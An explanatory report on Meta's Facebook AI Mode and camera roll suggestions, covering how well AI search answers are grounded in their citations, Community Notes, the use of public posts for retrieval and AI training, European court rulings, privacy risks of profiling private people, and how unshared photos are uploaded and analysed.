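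Neither study could properly check social media. Xu and colleagues left out Facebook, Instagram, Threads and similar sites because they often require a login and block automated visits. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Facebook's AI Mode relies mainly on such posts, so outside researchers would find it much harder to audit than Google's search.

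Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against lists of points that doctors had written for each question. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. On questions where the doctors had named an inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the overviews made one. Overviews whose statements were well supported by their citations scored no better than the others, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

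One possible explanation is that the model writes mostly from what it learned in training and the system finds matching links afterwards. Oumi's results would fit this. When Google changed models, accuracy rose, but the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Webb's comparison used only 158 questions, enough to suggest a real fall but too few to measure it precisely.

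A model can sometimes answer a medical question correctly despite bad citations, because its training included a great deal of medicine. Its training offers no similar help with a community pool's Saturday hours. In local searches, the retrieved source is probably the only evidence available, so poor grounding is likely to reduce accuracy more in AI Mode than it did in the health study.

As Common Sense Media explained, a link in an AI answer usually means that the system consulted the page and that the information may be there, whereas a researcher's footnote means that the source supports the statement.

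Journalists have also found poor sourcing in AI assistants' answers about news. In a study by the BBC and the EBU (2025), an alliance of public broadcasters, journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The study did not cover Meta AI.

### Why small error rates add up

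Suppose an answer about a pool gives its address, Saturday hours, price, minimum age and water temperature. If each of these five claims is 95% likely to be right, and an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly one such answer in four would contain a mistake.

The claims in a real answer depend on each other. If the system picks the wrong pool, it may also get the address, hours and price wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers are completely free of mistakes at the same overall error rate.

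In the study by Xu and colleagues, a typical overview contained 12 claims, and 89% of all claims had support. If errors were independent, about 25% of 12-claim overviews would be fully supported. Across overviews of all lengths, 42% were, so more than half contained at least one claim that the study could not confirm from the sources. Some of the difference between 25% and 42% arises because short overviews have fewer chances to go wrong, but the clustering of errors in the same overviews probably explains much of the rest.

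### The value of local knowledge

Meta's case for AI Mode is that people want the "culture, opinions, and recommendations" that others share (quoted by Jungco). This argument has some merit. A parent who lives near a lake knows which end is shallow, where the wasps are and whether the café will warm a bottle, none of which will be on the council's page. Johnson's mini golf course and barbecue restaurant are modest examples of what this kind of search can find.

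Google's system also relies more on ordinary people's posts for subjects where experience matters. Xu and colleagues found that sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit supplied 29% of its citations for beauty and fashion and 27% for cars, but only 11% for health.

There is also no strong evidence that using Facebook as a source makes an answer wrong. In Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most cited source. AI Overviews cited it in 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones, according to the Miami Herald. The gap is small, and could exist because obscure questions are both harder to answer and more likely to lead to a Facebook page.

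Relying on posts can make answers less accurate, because nobody has to check posts before they appear and people have reasons to plant false ones. A restaurant owner could repeat Germain's trick with a few enthusiastic comments in a neighbourhood group. A system that searches the open web can compare such comments with a newspaper review or a government page, but AI Mode has less to compare them with if most of what it retrieves is other posts. It could also present a rumour as a consensus because ten people repeated it.

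It helps to ask whether the person who wrote the post was in a position to know. Parents can say whether their children enjoyed the mini golf, and if they disagree, both opinions are useful. But they are a poor source on the right dose of a medicine, even if many of them agree. Meta's example of summer outings suits AI Mode well, but people can also type medical questions into the search bar.

### Fact-checking and Community Notes

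From 2016, Meta paid independent fact-checking organisations to review suspicious Facebook posts in the United States. It labelled the posts they judged false and showed them to fewer people. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace the American programme with Community Notes, a system modelled on one used by X (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

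A community note is a short correction or piece of context that users write and attach to a post. Meta has to approve the writers, but anyone can rate a note, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control which notes appear, but it also keeps most notes from appearing. In September 2025, Meta said it had published 6% of the more than 15,000 notes that users had written. By the end of that month, it had published more than 2,000.

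The European fact-checkers' network EFCSN compares the 900 notes that appeared in the first six months with the about 35 million Facebook posts that Meta labelled in the European Union, based on professional fact-checkers' work, over a similar period. The network represents the people whose contracts are at stake, and the comparison slightly favours them because Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same post. The gap would still be very large after a generous allowance for copies.

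In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about content, wrote that notes could improve discussion if they appeared quickly and in sufficient numbers. But it warned that delays and the small number of published notes could limit their value against misinformation. The board did not assess Meta's decision to end its fact-checking in the United States.

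Meta still removes false posts that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, according to its *Community Notes PAO* (2026). AI Mode should not be able to retrieve these posts after Meta deletes them, if the search index is up to date. Most false posts do not meet that threshold, and in the United States Meta now relies largely on community notes for those.

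Community Notes can appear on public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which is much the same material that AI Mode searches. Meta could use the notes to exclude disputed posts, or give them to the language model along with the posts. It is unclear whether AI Mode does either. If it does neither, someone using AI Mode could get a false claim without the correction shown under the original post. Ranking may not push such posts down, because Meta said in 2025 that notes, unlike fact-checks, would not reduce a post's distribution.

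Notes would probably not have helped with the swimming pool, because people write them about claims that spread widely, and hardly anyone would write one about a pool's opening hours. On Facebook, a neighbour who has been to the pool recently usually corrects that kind of mistake in a comment, and AI Mode can use the correction only if it reads the comments as well as the post.

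## Whose posts are used and what people can refuse

Meta's search system can look up a public Facebook comment and pass it to a language model that is answering someone's question. Meta can also add the comment to the data it uses to train a model. Coverage of AI Mode often does not distinguish between these uses. Da Costa, in *Meta’s New Facebook AI Mode*, warned that AI Mode has no off switch and named six places with "limited opt-out rights". However, the objection form that Meta offers in some countries applies to training and would not keep a comment out of an AI Mode answer.

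### Retrieval and training

Retrieval requires a stored copy, so the model can't retrieve the comment once Meta removes it from its search index.

The model is trained beforehand on trillions of fragments of text, images and sound, and nobody can later pick out the change that a particular comment made to it. The model may still reproduce a passage from its training data, especially one that appeared many times. Deleting a comment therefore protects well against retrieval but does little about training that has already happened.

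The version of Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) in force when AI Mode launched lists running AI features and training AI as separate purposes. The first falls under "Providing and improving Meta Products" and the second under "Developing and improving AI at Meta". Meta issued a new version on 23 July 2026, and a line-by-line comparison by ConductAtlas shows that both purposes remain.

Training is the only purpose for which the policy limits Meta to public content. For providing products, the policy lists posts and comments without that restriction, and also messages, "subject to applicable law". The promise that AI Mode uses only what people say publicly comes from the launch announcement. Meta could probably extend AI Mode to friends-only posts without rewriting this part of the policy, as long as it showed each post only to the friends it was shared with.

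The Next Web reported that Meta did not say whether users or Group administrators can keep public posts out of AI Mode. Whether people can refuse to have their data used for AI training depends on the country. Where Meta accepts objections, it confirms by email that it won't use the person's public information or AI chats "for future development and improvement of generative AI models", according to a copy of Meta's form. One objection covers every account in the same Accounts Centre, Meta's tool for linking accounts. The quoted wording doesn't mention retrieval, so a person who has objected could presumably still appear in an AI Mode answer.

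People can also limit who sees their posts. Facebook has a single setting that stops all of a user's past posts from being public, and Instagram users can make a whole account private. As Weatherbed pointed out in *Meta fed its AI on almost everything you’ve posted publicly since 2007*, this stops Meta from collecting the posts for training in future but doesn't delete what it has already collected. Meta has not disclosed what AI Mode does with posts that were public and later became private, though a well-maintained index would drop them quickly.

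### One comment in a public Group

Suppose that in 2023 Ana Reyes, a mother in Seattle, answered a question in a public Group for local parents. She wrote that the water at the lake beach stays shallow as far as the second buoy, and that she takes her son there on Tuesdays after his physiotherapy.

In June 2026, a stranger asks AI Mode for a beach that is safe for toddlers. Ana's comment is public, so the system may retrieve it. A good answer would mention the buoy and leave out the physiotherapy, but Meta has not described a rule that ensures this. Its announcement also doesn't mention notifying people when their posts appear in answers, so Ana will probably never know whether her comment was used.

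If she did find out, she couldn't restrict the comment to friends, because the Group's settings determine who can see it. She could delete it, and new answers should then stop using it, though Meta has not said how soon. The stranger would still have the old answer.

Meta may also have trained a model on the comment at any time since 2023. On a page about its training data, Meta says that it continuously adds public posts from Facebook and Instagram, that the datasets may include names, and that it removes identifying details from "certain data". Ana can't check whether her comment was included, but the chance isn't negligible. Weatherbed reports that in September 2024, Meta's global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, agreed before an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had used adults' public posts going back to 2007.

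Deleting the comment would not change a model that Meta has already trained. It might keep the comment out of the next model if Meta collects posts again for each one rather than reusing an old copy. Meta doesn't specify on its page which it does.

If Ana lived in Lisbon instead, she could object, and Meta would have to leave her comment out of future training. But if a friend had copied her advice and name into a public post, her objection wouldn't cover the copy. Meta warns in its objection form that it may still process information about people who object, or who don't use its products, when others mention them publicly or share images of them.

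### Private Groups, converted Groups and teenagers

The rules differ for other kinds of post, and for several of them Meta has addressed training but not AI Mode.

| Content | AI Mode answers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Adult's comment in a public Group | Meta may use it; no opt-out announced | Meta may use it; adults in some countries can object |
| Post in a private Group | Not public, so outside Meta's description | Meta says it uses only posts with a Public audience |
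| Old post in a Group that was private and is now public | Should stay out; Meta has not addressed it | Should stay out; Meta has not addressed it |
| New post in that Group | Same as any public Group | Same as any public Group |
| Teenager's public post | Meta's announcement gives no age limit | Meta says it excludes accounts of under-18s |

Private Groups are the simplest case in principle, but Forum, Meta's separate app for Groups, creates one uncertainty. In a hands-on test published on TechYes, Forum's Ask tab cited posts from Groups the tester had joined, but TechYes didn't say whether those Groups were private. Meta could show members posts from their own private Groups without revealing anything they couldn't already see, but it has not said whether any of its AI search tools do this.

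Private Groups that have become public are a harder case. Dag (2020), a Meta product manager, told members in *Privacy Matters* that private Groups could not become public. Meta dropped that rule five years later. According to Meta's *New Facebook Update Gives Group Admins More Flexibility While Protecting Member Privacy* (2025), an administrator can start the change, and the Group becomes public after three days unless another administrator cancels it. Members are notified but do not get to vote on the change.

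When a private Group becomes public, Meta keeps its old posts and comments visible only to administrators, moderators and people who were already members, while anyone can see new ones. A search index that recorded only the Group's current setting would therefore expose the old private posts. There is no evidence that AI Mode does this, but Meta's November 2025 post doesn't discuss AI search. The omission matters because a Group about an illness, for example, might become public to reach more people.

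It is also unclear what happens to a new comment on an old private post. Meta promises to protect content from the private period and says that comments on new content will be public, but neither statement covers this case. The comment probably has the same audience as the old post, as comments normally do.

Teenagers' posts have more protection from AI training than from retrieval by AI Mode. Claybaugh told the Australian inquiry that Meta doesn't take data from users under 18 for training, and Meta made the same promise for the EU in 2025. Meta's announcement of AI Mode doesn't mention teenagers' posts. Even for training, Claybaugh confirmed that Meta would use public photos of children on a parent's account, and couldn't say whether it used posts that today's adults wrote as children. That question now applies to a comment that a 16-year-old made in a public Group in 2024, because its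 author is now 18.

### Training on Europeans' posts

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interests" rather than consent, according to its policy as quoted by PPC Land (2025). This basis lets a company use people's data without asking first if it has a genuine interest and needs the data for it, and if those people's rights don't outweigh that interest. They can object to the use of their data.

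Meta planned to begin training AI on EU users' posts in June 2024 but postponed after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, raised concerns. The following spring, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would go ahead with adults' public posts and comments. Meta notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to the objection form. Training was due to begin on 27 May. Users can object at any time, according to the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), though a late objection can't undo earlier training. Some reports wrongly treated 27 May as the deadline for objecting.

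A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an interim injunction against Meta. The Hamburg commissioner also opened urgent proceedings, seeking to block training on Germans' data for at least three months (law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court refused the injunction on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later (Taylor Wessing, 2025, later summary).

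The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training an assistant that understands regional customs, and that anonymised or artificial data would not work as well. They considered it important that anyone could already read the posts and find them through search engines. Meta had also promised to remove some identifying details, and users could object or make their posts private.

But the court found that users could reasonably expect AI training only for posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, the start date Meta had originally announced that month. For older posts, the deciding factor was that users could object. Under this reasoning, Ana's 2023 comment would be lawful training material in Europe mainly because she could have refused.

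Her son would have a stronger complaint. The GDPR generally bans the use of health data unless the person has clearly made it public themselves, which the boy had not done. The court nevertheless held that the ban would apply to this kind of training only after the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. Few people will ask for the removal of a comment they have never seen. The court borrowed this approach from a 2019 EU ruling on search engines and acknowledged that the question might have to go to the European Court of Justice in a full trial.

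The ruling was provisional, based on a quick examination of the case. In August 2025, the higher regional court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected another organisation's application to stop Meta, finding that the matter wasn't urgent. In the commentary *AI hot mess*, law professor Pesch (2025) criticised both judgments. The Irish regulator did not forbid the training but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

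None of this settles whether AI Mode would be lawful in Europe. The Cologne judges expressly did not consider harm that the AI might do once people were using it, and said others could challenge that separately.

### The United Kingdom, Brazil and the United States

British law gives people much the same right to object as the GDPR. Meta paused its British and European training plans in June 2024, then announced in September that it would go ahead in Britain with a simpler objection form. The announcement came about eight months before training began in the EU.

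In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority went further and ordered Meta to stop. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform Brazilians and let them object. Some reports, such as GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data*, describe only the ban.

In the United States, no national law gives people a right to object, and Meta has not offered one for public posts. PolitiFact reported that users cannot opt out. IBTimes UK's *Meta To Use Public Photos and Posts To Train AI* had a headline offering to show Americans how to opt out, but the article said they had no built-in way to do so. State privacy laws offer limited help. California's, for example, largely exempts information that people have made available to the general public.

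Da Costa lists the EU, the UK, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland as places with opt-out rights. Meta's announcement confirms this for the EU, and its agreements with regulators support it for the UK and Brazil. Da Costa gave no source for Japan, South Korea or Switzerland, and the article also wrongly named Llama 3 as the model behind AI Mode. People in those three countries would do better to look for the objection form in their account than to rely on the list.

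Da Costa also wrote that regulatory scrutiny was growing in places covered by the GDPR, but did not name an investigation of AI Mode. The German, Irish, British and Brazilian cases were all about training. If AI Mode was rolling out in the United States, as The Next Web reported, European regulators may have had little reason to examine it.

### Whether posting publicly is consent

Meta's case for AI Mode depends on the audience setting. Ana chose a Group that anyone could read, including the person who asked about beaches. Dag made a similar argument in 2020, when Meta began showing public Group discussions to more non-members. "The audience of Public Groups hasn't changed", Dag wrote, but acknowledged that more people would probably see the posts.

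*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, helps explain what that argument misses. Nissenbaum rejected the idea that information is either private and protected or public and free for any use. People share information within a context, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, that has its own expectations. Patients who tell a doctor about their drinking expect the doctor to share it with a specialist if necessary, but not with their employer.

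Whether a new use respects those expectations depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. In the parents' Group, Ana told other parents about her son's treatment to explain why she knew the beach on Tuesdays. The unwritten terms were that people help each other and might one day ask her a question too. AI Mode gives the information to someone outside the Group who owes her nothing and may not even see her name. This changes the recipient and the terms, even though the audience setting is the same.

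On this view, clicking "Public" once can't count as consent to every later use, especially uses that didn't exist at the time. The Cologne court reached a similar conclusion about posts from before June 2024, but still allowed Meta to use them.

Under Nissenbaum's account, a new practice that departs from old expectations can still be justified if it serves the purpose of the context better, so AI Mode isn't automatically wrong. Parents share advice about beaches so that children can swim safely. An answer that passes on the detail about the buoy serves that purpose, and few parents would object to that part.

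The main reply is that public posts were already searchable. Facebook has had a search engine for years, so in 2023 anyone could have looked for Ana's comment by searching for "shallow beach" and scrolling through the results. Outside search engines can also index public pages. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Meta's policy now makes clear that these search engines then use the content under their own terms.

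This reply is convincing for a popular page or a creator's Reel, which people publish to attract strangers, but weaker for the fortieth comment under a three-year-old question. Few strangers would have scrolled that far, and people who write such comments rely on that, even if they don't think about it. The American legal term for this is "practical obscurity". In 1989, the US Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even though the individual entries were public somewhere, because gathering them from courthouses took a lot of work.

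### Searching for a named person

Ditter called AI Mode "a goldmine for cybercriminals". The summary of Ditter's video doesn't describe an actual case, but one plausible danger is that a search could gather scattered details about one person.

Suppose Ana also complained on the council's public page about a broken street light outside 14 Alder Street, and posted a public Instagram Reel of the expensive bicycle in her garage. Her sister wrote publicly that the whole family would fly to Portugal on the ninth. Each post made sense where it appeared and would be little help to a burglar on its own. But an answer to "What can you tell me about Ana Reyes in Seattle?" could combine her address, the bicycle and the date of her trip. A fraudster could also use her Tuesday appointments to write a convincing fake message from the physiotherapy clinic.

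It isn't known whether AI Mode would produce such an answer. The tool might refuse questions about private individuals, fail to connect the posts, or mix up two women with the same name. Meta's announcement doesn't mention any limit on searches for people.

The argument that the posts were already searchable is weakest here. AI Mode adds little to the danger from an obsessed former partner, who already knows where to look and with patience could have found all four posts by hand. But a fraudster choosing among thousands of targets can't spend an afternoon on each. If a search takes ten seconds, the fraudster can target people who weren't previously worth the effort.

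European judges have treated searches for a name as a special case since 2014, when the European Court of Justice ruled on a Spanish man's complaint against Google. The court reasoned that a list of results for a name lets anyone assemble a profile of that person. It gave people a right to have some results removed from such searches, even when the original page stays online. A written answer goes further than a list because the software assembles the profile itself.

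The Cologne ruling is also less useful to Meta for this kind of search. The consumer organisation had argued that training on both Facebook and Instagram posts broke the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court disagreed because Meta was not deliberately linking a user's Facebook data with the same user's Instagram data. An answer about Ana that drew on her Facebook comments and her Instagram Reel would link her data in that way.

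Nissenbaum's account explains the harm better, because a profile of Ana fits none of the contexts in which she and her sister were writing. It also suggests a sensible limit: answer questions about beaches, but refuse to compile profiles of private people. That limit would need exceptions. Someone who asks whether a named plumber is reliable has a fair reason to want other customers' opinions, and the plumber probably wants them to ask. The exceptions should cover details about the work a person offers to the public, and the software would have to identify these cases correctly from a short question.

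If Meta doesn't set such a limit, Ana can only partly protect herself. She can delete her two comments and make her Instagram account private, but the date of the flight is in her sister's post, and Ana would have to ask her to take it down.

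## Camera roll suggestions: collages and videos from unshared photos

Camera roll suggestions draw on the photos and videos stored on a person's phone, most of which have never left it, whereas AI Mode draws on what people chose to publish. A camera roll can include holiday pictures, receipts, photos of rashes taken for a doctor and screenshots of bank balances. Facebook has to sort through this mixture before it can suggest a collage, and the owner doesn't choose which pictures it considers.

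### The phone's permission and Facebook's two switches

The phone controls whether an app can open the camera roll. ExpressVPN explains that full access covers every photo and video until the owner changes the setting. Limited access covers only the pictures the owner picks. Most people probably grant access because they want to post a photo.

Facebook also has its own settings page, called "Camera roll sharing suggestions". In August 2025 the page had two switches, according to a ZDNET article reprinted as Jikguard's *Meta might be secretly scanning your phone's camera roll* (2025). One let Facebook suggest unposted pictures while the user browsed, based on simple data such as a photo's date and whether the owner had marked it as a favourite. The other allowed "cloud processing", in which Facebook kept uploading pictures to Meta's servers and turned them into collages, recaps or AI-restyled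 versions.

Meta calls camera roll suggestions opt-in, a label that fits cloud processing better than the browsing suggestions. Which?'s *Facebook could be accessing your photos* quotes the app's explanation that when people let Facebook open their camera roll to post photos, it also uses dates and favourites to make suggestions, and that they can turn this off. People who gave the permission for posting therefore have to opt out of the suggestions. ConductAtlas's copy of Meta's privacy policy also links the phone's permission to the collection of metadata, such as the date and time of each photo. One stated use is reminding people that they have new photos to upload.

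### From the camera roll to a finished collage

Cloud processing begins with a prompt, which people in the 2025 test saw when they tried to make a Facebook story. In the October 2025 version, quoted by PPC Land, Meta told users it would keep selecting photos and videos by "info like time, location or themes" and copying them to its servers. It also said that only the user could see the suggestions, and that it wouldn't use the pictures to target ads but would check them "for safety and integrity purposes".

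Tapping Allow also meant accepting Meta's AI terms. Those terms allowed Meta to analyse facial features, dates, and the presence of other people or objects, according to Nguyen's June 2025 report for The Verge, *Facebook is starting to feed its AI with private, unpublished photos*. *Facebook’s new feature will stalk your camera roll* (van Soest, 2025) also lists the type of photo and the owner's favourites as signals.

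Dates and locations are enough to identify some events. Forty photos taken over one weekend, two hundred miles from home, are probably from a trip. Finding themes such as dogs or graduations requires software that analyzes the images themselves. Meta hasn't explained whether this analysis happens on the phone before the upload or on its servers afterwards. If it happens on the servers, Facebook must upload many photos that it won't use, because a photo of a receipt has much the same metadata as a photo of a birthday cake.

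Meta told The Verge that it could retrieve only 30 days' worth of unpublished pictures at a time from users who opted in. Suggestions on themes such as pets, weddings and graduations could include older pictures. The 30-day window moves forward each day, so someone who leaves the feature on for a year could send Meta pictures from the whole year.

The system then makes an edit, collage or video and shows it to the user in Stories, Feed or Memories, a bookmark in the Facebook app. Nobody else sees it unless the user shares it with an audience they choose.

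The collage cutouts that Meta added in June 2026 presumably work by tracing a person's outline, removing the background and placing the figure on a designed page. The template for a month of "friend hangs" fits the 30-day limit. It isn't clear how Facebook decides that the people in a photo are friends. It could look for recent pictures of several people, or for faces that keep recurring. Meta announced no change to what it uploads or keeps, either for the cutouts or for the new video transitions.

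### From the first tests to Europe

In November 2015, Facebook was testing a similar feature in Messenger called Photo Magic, which looked for friends' faces in new photos and offered to send the pictures to those friends. It was optional too, but Fortune (2015) expected privacy complaints because Facebook was seeking content from outside its own platform.

The current feature became widely known on 27 June 2025, when TechCrunch reported the "cloud processing" prompt. Some early criticism was overstated. The Verge initially implied that Meta was already training AI on the photos, then corrected this after Meta objected. A Reddit user complained that Facebook had redrawn her wedding photos in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli without her knowledge, but those photos were already on Facebook, so her case isn't evidence of how Facebook uses camera rolls.

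On 17 October 2025, Meta's *New Facebook Feature Suggests Edits and Collages to Share* (2025) announced the release of camera roll suggestions in the United States and Canada. Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026) announced their release in the EU and the UK in April 2026. The additions followed in June.

### Whether the photos train models or target ads

Meta has worded its promise about AI training differently at each stage. During the 2025 test, it said camera roll pictures might improve the suggestions but did not improve AI models "in this test". It wouldn't tell The Verge whether that might change.

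In October, Meta said it did not use the pictures to improve its AI "unless you choose to edit this media with our AI tools, or share". PetaPixel's *Meta Wants Its AI to Learn From Your Camera Roll* (2025) called this a significant caveat because sharing is the whole purpose of the feature. Meta spokesperson Mari Melguizio replied that the company did not use pictures uploaded only to make suggestions to improve its AI. This exclusion no longer applied if users edited a suggestion with AI or published it, a condition that The Express Tribune's *Facebook tests AI tool that scans users’ camera rolls for “shareworthy” photos* (2025) also reported.

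For Europe, Meta changed the exception so that it applies to pictures when people "publish or share them in interactions with any AI at Meta feature". This could cover a collage published anywhere, or only pictures used with an AI feature, such as a photo sent to Meta AI in a chat. Under the second reading, the exception would not apply to an ordinary post.

The December 2025 version of Meta's privacy policy supports the narrower reading. It lists public content and interactions with Meta's AI as material for developing AI, but not camera roll content. A collage shared only with friends, without an AI edit, isn't public and doesn't seem to be an interaction with AI. But the October wording, "or share", has no such limit, and Meta could argue that accepting a collage made by AI is an interaction. The safer assumption is that sharing a suggestion makes it available for training. It is unclear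 whether that would include the full-size originals or only the finished collage, though Melguizio's answer was about suggestions, which suggests only the collage.

Meta said in the prompt, and again in an April 2026 announcement, that it doesn't use camera roll pictures to target ads. Its privacy policy is broader, and lists content from "camera roll settings" among the information it may use to personalise its products, including ads. The two don't strictly conflict, since the policy covers many features and Meta says that what it uses depends on the circumstances. But the protection comes from the prompt and the announcement, so Meta could withdraw it without rewriting that part of the policy.

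Editing a suggestion may weaken this protection as well. Naidu reported that, since December 2025, the policy has allowed Meta to use people's interactions with its AI to personalise ads. If a father asks the AI to turn a photo of his newborn into a storybook picture, Meta could presumably use that request to show him ads for prams, even though it promises not to use the untouched photo.

### Faces, Illinois and Texas

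Software can detect that a photo contains a face, group photos that show the same face, or match a face to a name. Meta's AI terms in 2025, as quoted by the Louisiana radio station KPEL, required users to agree to AI analysis of their images, "including facial features". This wording covers all three uses. In its privacy policy, Meta promises not to use face data to identify people when it fits masks and filters, but the promise doesn't cover collages. Facebook shut down its face-recognition system in 2021, and there's no evidence that camera roll suggestions have revived it.

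Meta left Illinois and Texas out of the 2025 test. ZDNET attributed this to the states' privacy laws, which restrict the collection of biometric data such as face scans. Meta had already settled an Illinois case over face data for $650 million in 2021, according to Fortune (2022), and Texas sued the next year, alleging that Facebook had captured biometric data from pictures people uploaded to share with family and friends. Meta settled that case for $1.4 billion in 2024.

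Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026) notes that Washington also has a separate biometric privacy law, but ZDNET did not list Washington among the excluded states. Meta's October announcement mentioned no exceptions within the United States, so it is unclear whether Illinois and Texas are still excluded.

Excluding users in Illinois and Texas does not keep residents of those states out of other people's photos. The security company Malwarebytes asked in *Facebook wants to look at your entire camera roll for “AI restyling”* what happens to pictures from a trip to see friends in Chicago or Austin. The AI terms required users to agree not to upload images they "know to contain individuals that reside in Illinois or Texas" unless they could legally consent on those people's behalf, according to BGR's *Meta Might Be Scanning Your Photos Without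 You Knowing*.

People can follow that rule when they choose a picture to send to a chatbot, but it makes little sense when Facebook chooses the pictures. A user with photos of a cousin who lives in Chicago could break it without selecting any of them. The clause may no longer apply, since Meta shortened its global AI terms in 2026, as Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reported, and has separate terms for the UK, the EU and Brazil.

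### One phone with 2,000 photos

Suppose Marta, the sister of Ana Reyes in Seattle, has 2,000 photos on her phone and has given Facebook full access to them. After coming home from the family's holiday in Portugal, she allows cloud processing. She took 120 of the photos in the past 30 days, and another 200 are older but fit themes such as birthdays and pets. She shares one collage of eight holiday photos with her friends, without making any AI edits herself. Ten days later, she turns both switches off.

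The table assumes that Facebook uploads every photo it could select, though the real number may be much lower.

| Marta's photos | Number | While the feature is on | After she turns it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent, not shared | 112 | Facebook uploads them to Meta's servers | Meta starts removing them after 30 days |
| Older, matching a theme | 200 | Facebook uploads them to Meta's servers | Meta starts removing them after 30 days |
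| In the shared collage | 8 | Facebook uploads them; friends see the collage | The collage stays up until Marta deletes it; unclear for the originals |
| All others | 1,680 | They stay on the phone, but Facebook can read their dates | They stay on the phone |

Facebook may have copied 320 photos to produce a collage of eight. ZDNET, citing its sister site CNET, said Meta deletes the other 312 after 30 days, but Nguyen wrote that Meta starts removing them then. Neither gave a date by which all of them would be gone.

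Meta also hasn't said publicly what happens to the information its software drew from the photos, such as a label marking a child or a beach, or to the collages Marta ignored. It hasn't said what happens to a photo she deleted from her phone after Facebook uploaded it, either. If the safety check flagged a picture, Meta might keep it longer, because its privacy policy allows extended storage when it investigates possible violations. Otherwise, under the policy, Meta decides how long to keep information "on a case-by-case basis".

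Meta may hand over camera roll content in response to legal requests such as search warrants. While Meta's copies exist, police who want Marta's photos could go to Meta instead of seizing her phone.

To switch everything off, Marta opens the menu in the Facebook app, then Settings & Privacy, Settings, and "Camera roll sharing suggestions". She can't do this from a desktop browser, according to AppleInsider. Van Soest says the choice applies to every device on her account.

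She can also block Facebook's access to her photos in the phone's settings. On an iPhone, she can go to Privacy & Security, then Photos, then Facebook, and select None. On most Android phones, the setting is in the Facebook app's permissions, under "Photos and videos". It makes sense to turn off Facebook's own switches first, because blocking access on the phone stops Facebook from reading more pictures, but turning off cloud processing is the only step Meta has said removes copies already uploaded. Marta can then download her account data to check what is left.

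### Did users know what they agreed to?

The prompt describes the upload clearly enough that a careful reader would learn that Facebook will keep copying pictures to Meta's servers and checking them. But it appeared while people were trying to make a story, when many would tap whatever closed it. The lines PPC Land quotes also don't cover how long Meta keeps the copies.

ZDNET's reporter found both switches on and vaguely remembered dismissing a prompt, but not which button they had tapped. The site's editorial director also found them on and hadn't known about the feature. In June 2026, *Is Facebook Scanning Your Camera Roll?*, from the university advice service N.C. Cooperative Extension, stated that cloud processing is on by default for all users.

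According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Might Be Accessing Your Camera Roll Without Permission*, Meta answered that the features are opt-in. Meta is probably right about cloud processing. A hurried tap on Allow would explain what ZDNET's staff found, and ZDNET did not try a newly created account, which would have been a better test. The browsing suggestions are different because, according to the app's explanation, they are included in the phone's permission. Even if Meta's account is accurate, people who can't remember agreeing were not well informed.

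Digital Camera World's *If the Facebook app wants Meta’s AI to access my iPhone's camera roll* pointed out that the AI terms made informed agreement harder still by warning users not to share sensitive information. People can leave such information out of a chat, but to keep it out of cloud processing they would have to clear out their camera roll first or give Facebook limited access to it.

### Friends and children in the photos

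Ana's seven-year-old son is in many of the Portugal pictures. Marta agreed to have them analysed, but she isn't his parent, and nobody asked Ana. This wouldn't be unusual, because birthdays and graduations, two of the themes in Meta's original prompt, are largely about children.

Malwarebytes gave more serious examples, such as photos of children in the bath and intimate pictures of a partner. It noted that Meta reserved the right to have people review content, in some cases through outside companies. Most checks are presumably automatic, and reserving this right doesn't mean that an employee looks through camera rolls. But Meta's announcements of the feature mention no exclusion for children or nudity, so parents can't assume there is one.

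Meta has a stricter rule for a feature that makes AI images of users, who must promise that the photos they supply show nobody else. Applying that rule to camera roll suggestions would prevent collages of friends, but Meta could let users exclude particular albums or people.

The EU's GDPR doesn't apply to individuals who handle photos for purely personal purposes, so Marta could keep pictures of her nephew on her phone in Lisbon without needing a legal basis. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes them for her. Meta would need its own legal basis for analysing the boy's picture, and Marta's tap on Allow can't serve as his consent. Meta's April announcement describes the user's permission but doesn't discuss other people in the photos.

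Meta's main reply to its critics is that the user stays in control, because suggestions are private and the user decides "what to share, when to share, and with whom". This argument is better than it may seem, because most of the harm a photo can do comes from other people seeing it. Here nobody else does unless Marta posts it, which she could have done without the feature. People also back up their photos to Google and Apple without asking everyone in them.

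But people use a backup to keep a copy of every photo, and Marta wanted a collage. As Nguyen pointed out, Google had also said that it did not train generative AI on personal data from Google Photos. Meta, at the time, would not make a lasting promise about unpublished pictures. Only Marta controls what is shared, so Ana has no say in whether Meta analyses her son's face, and no way to find out.

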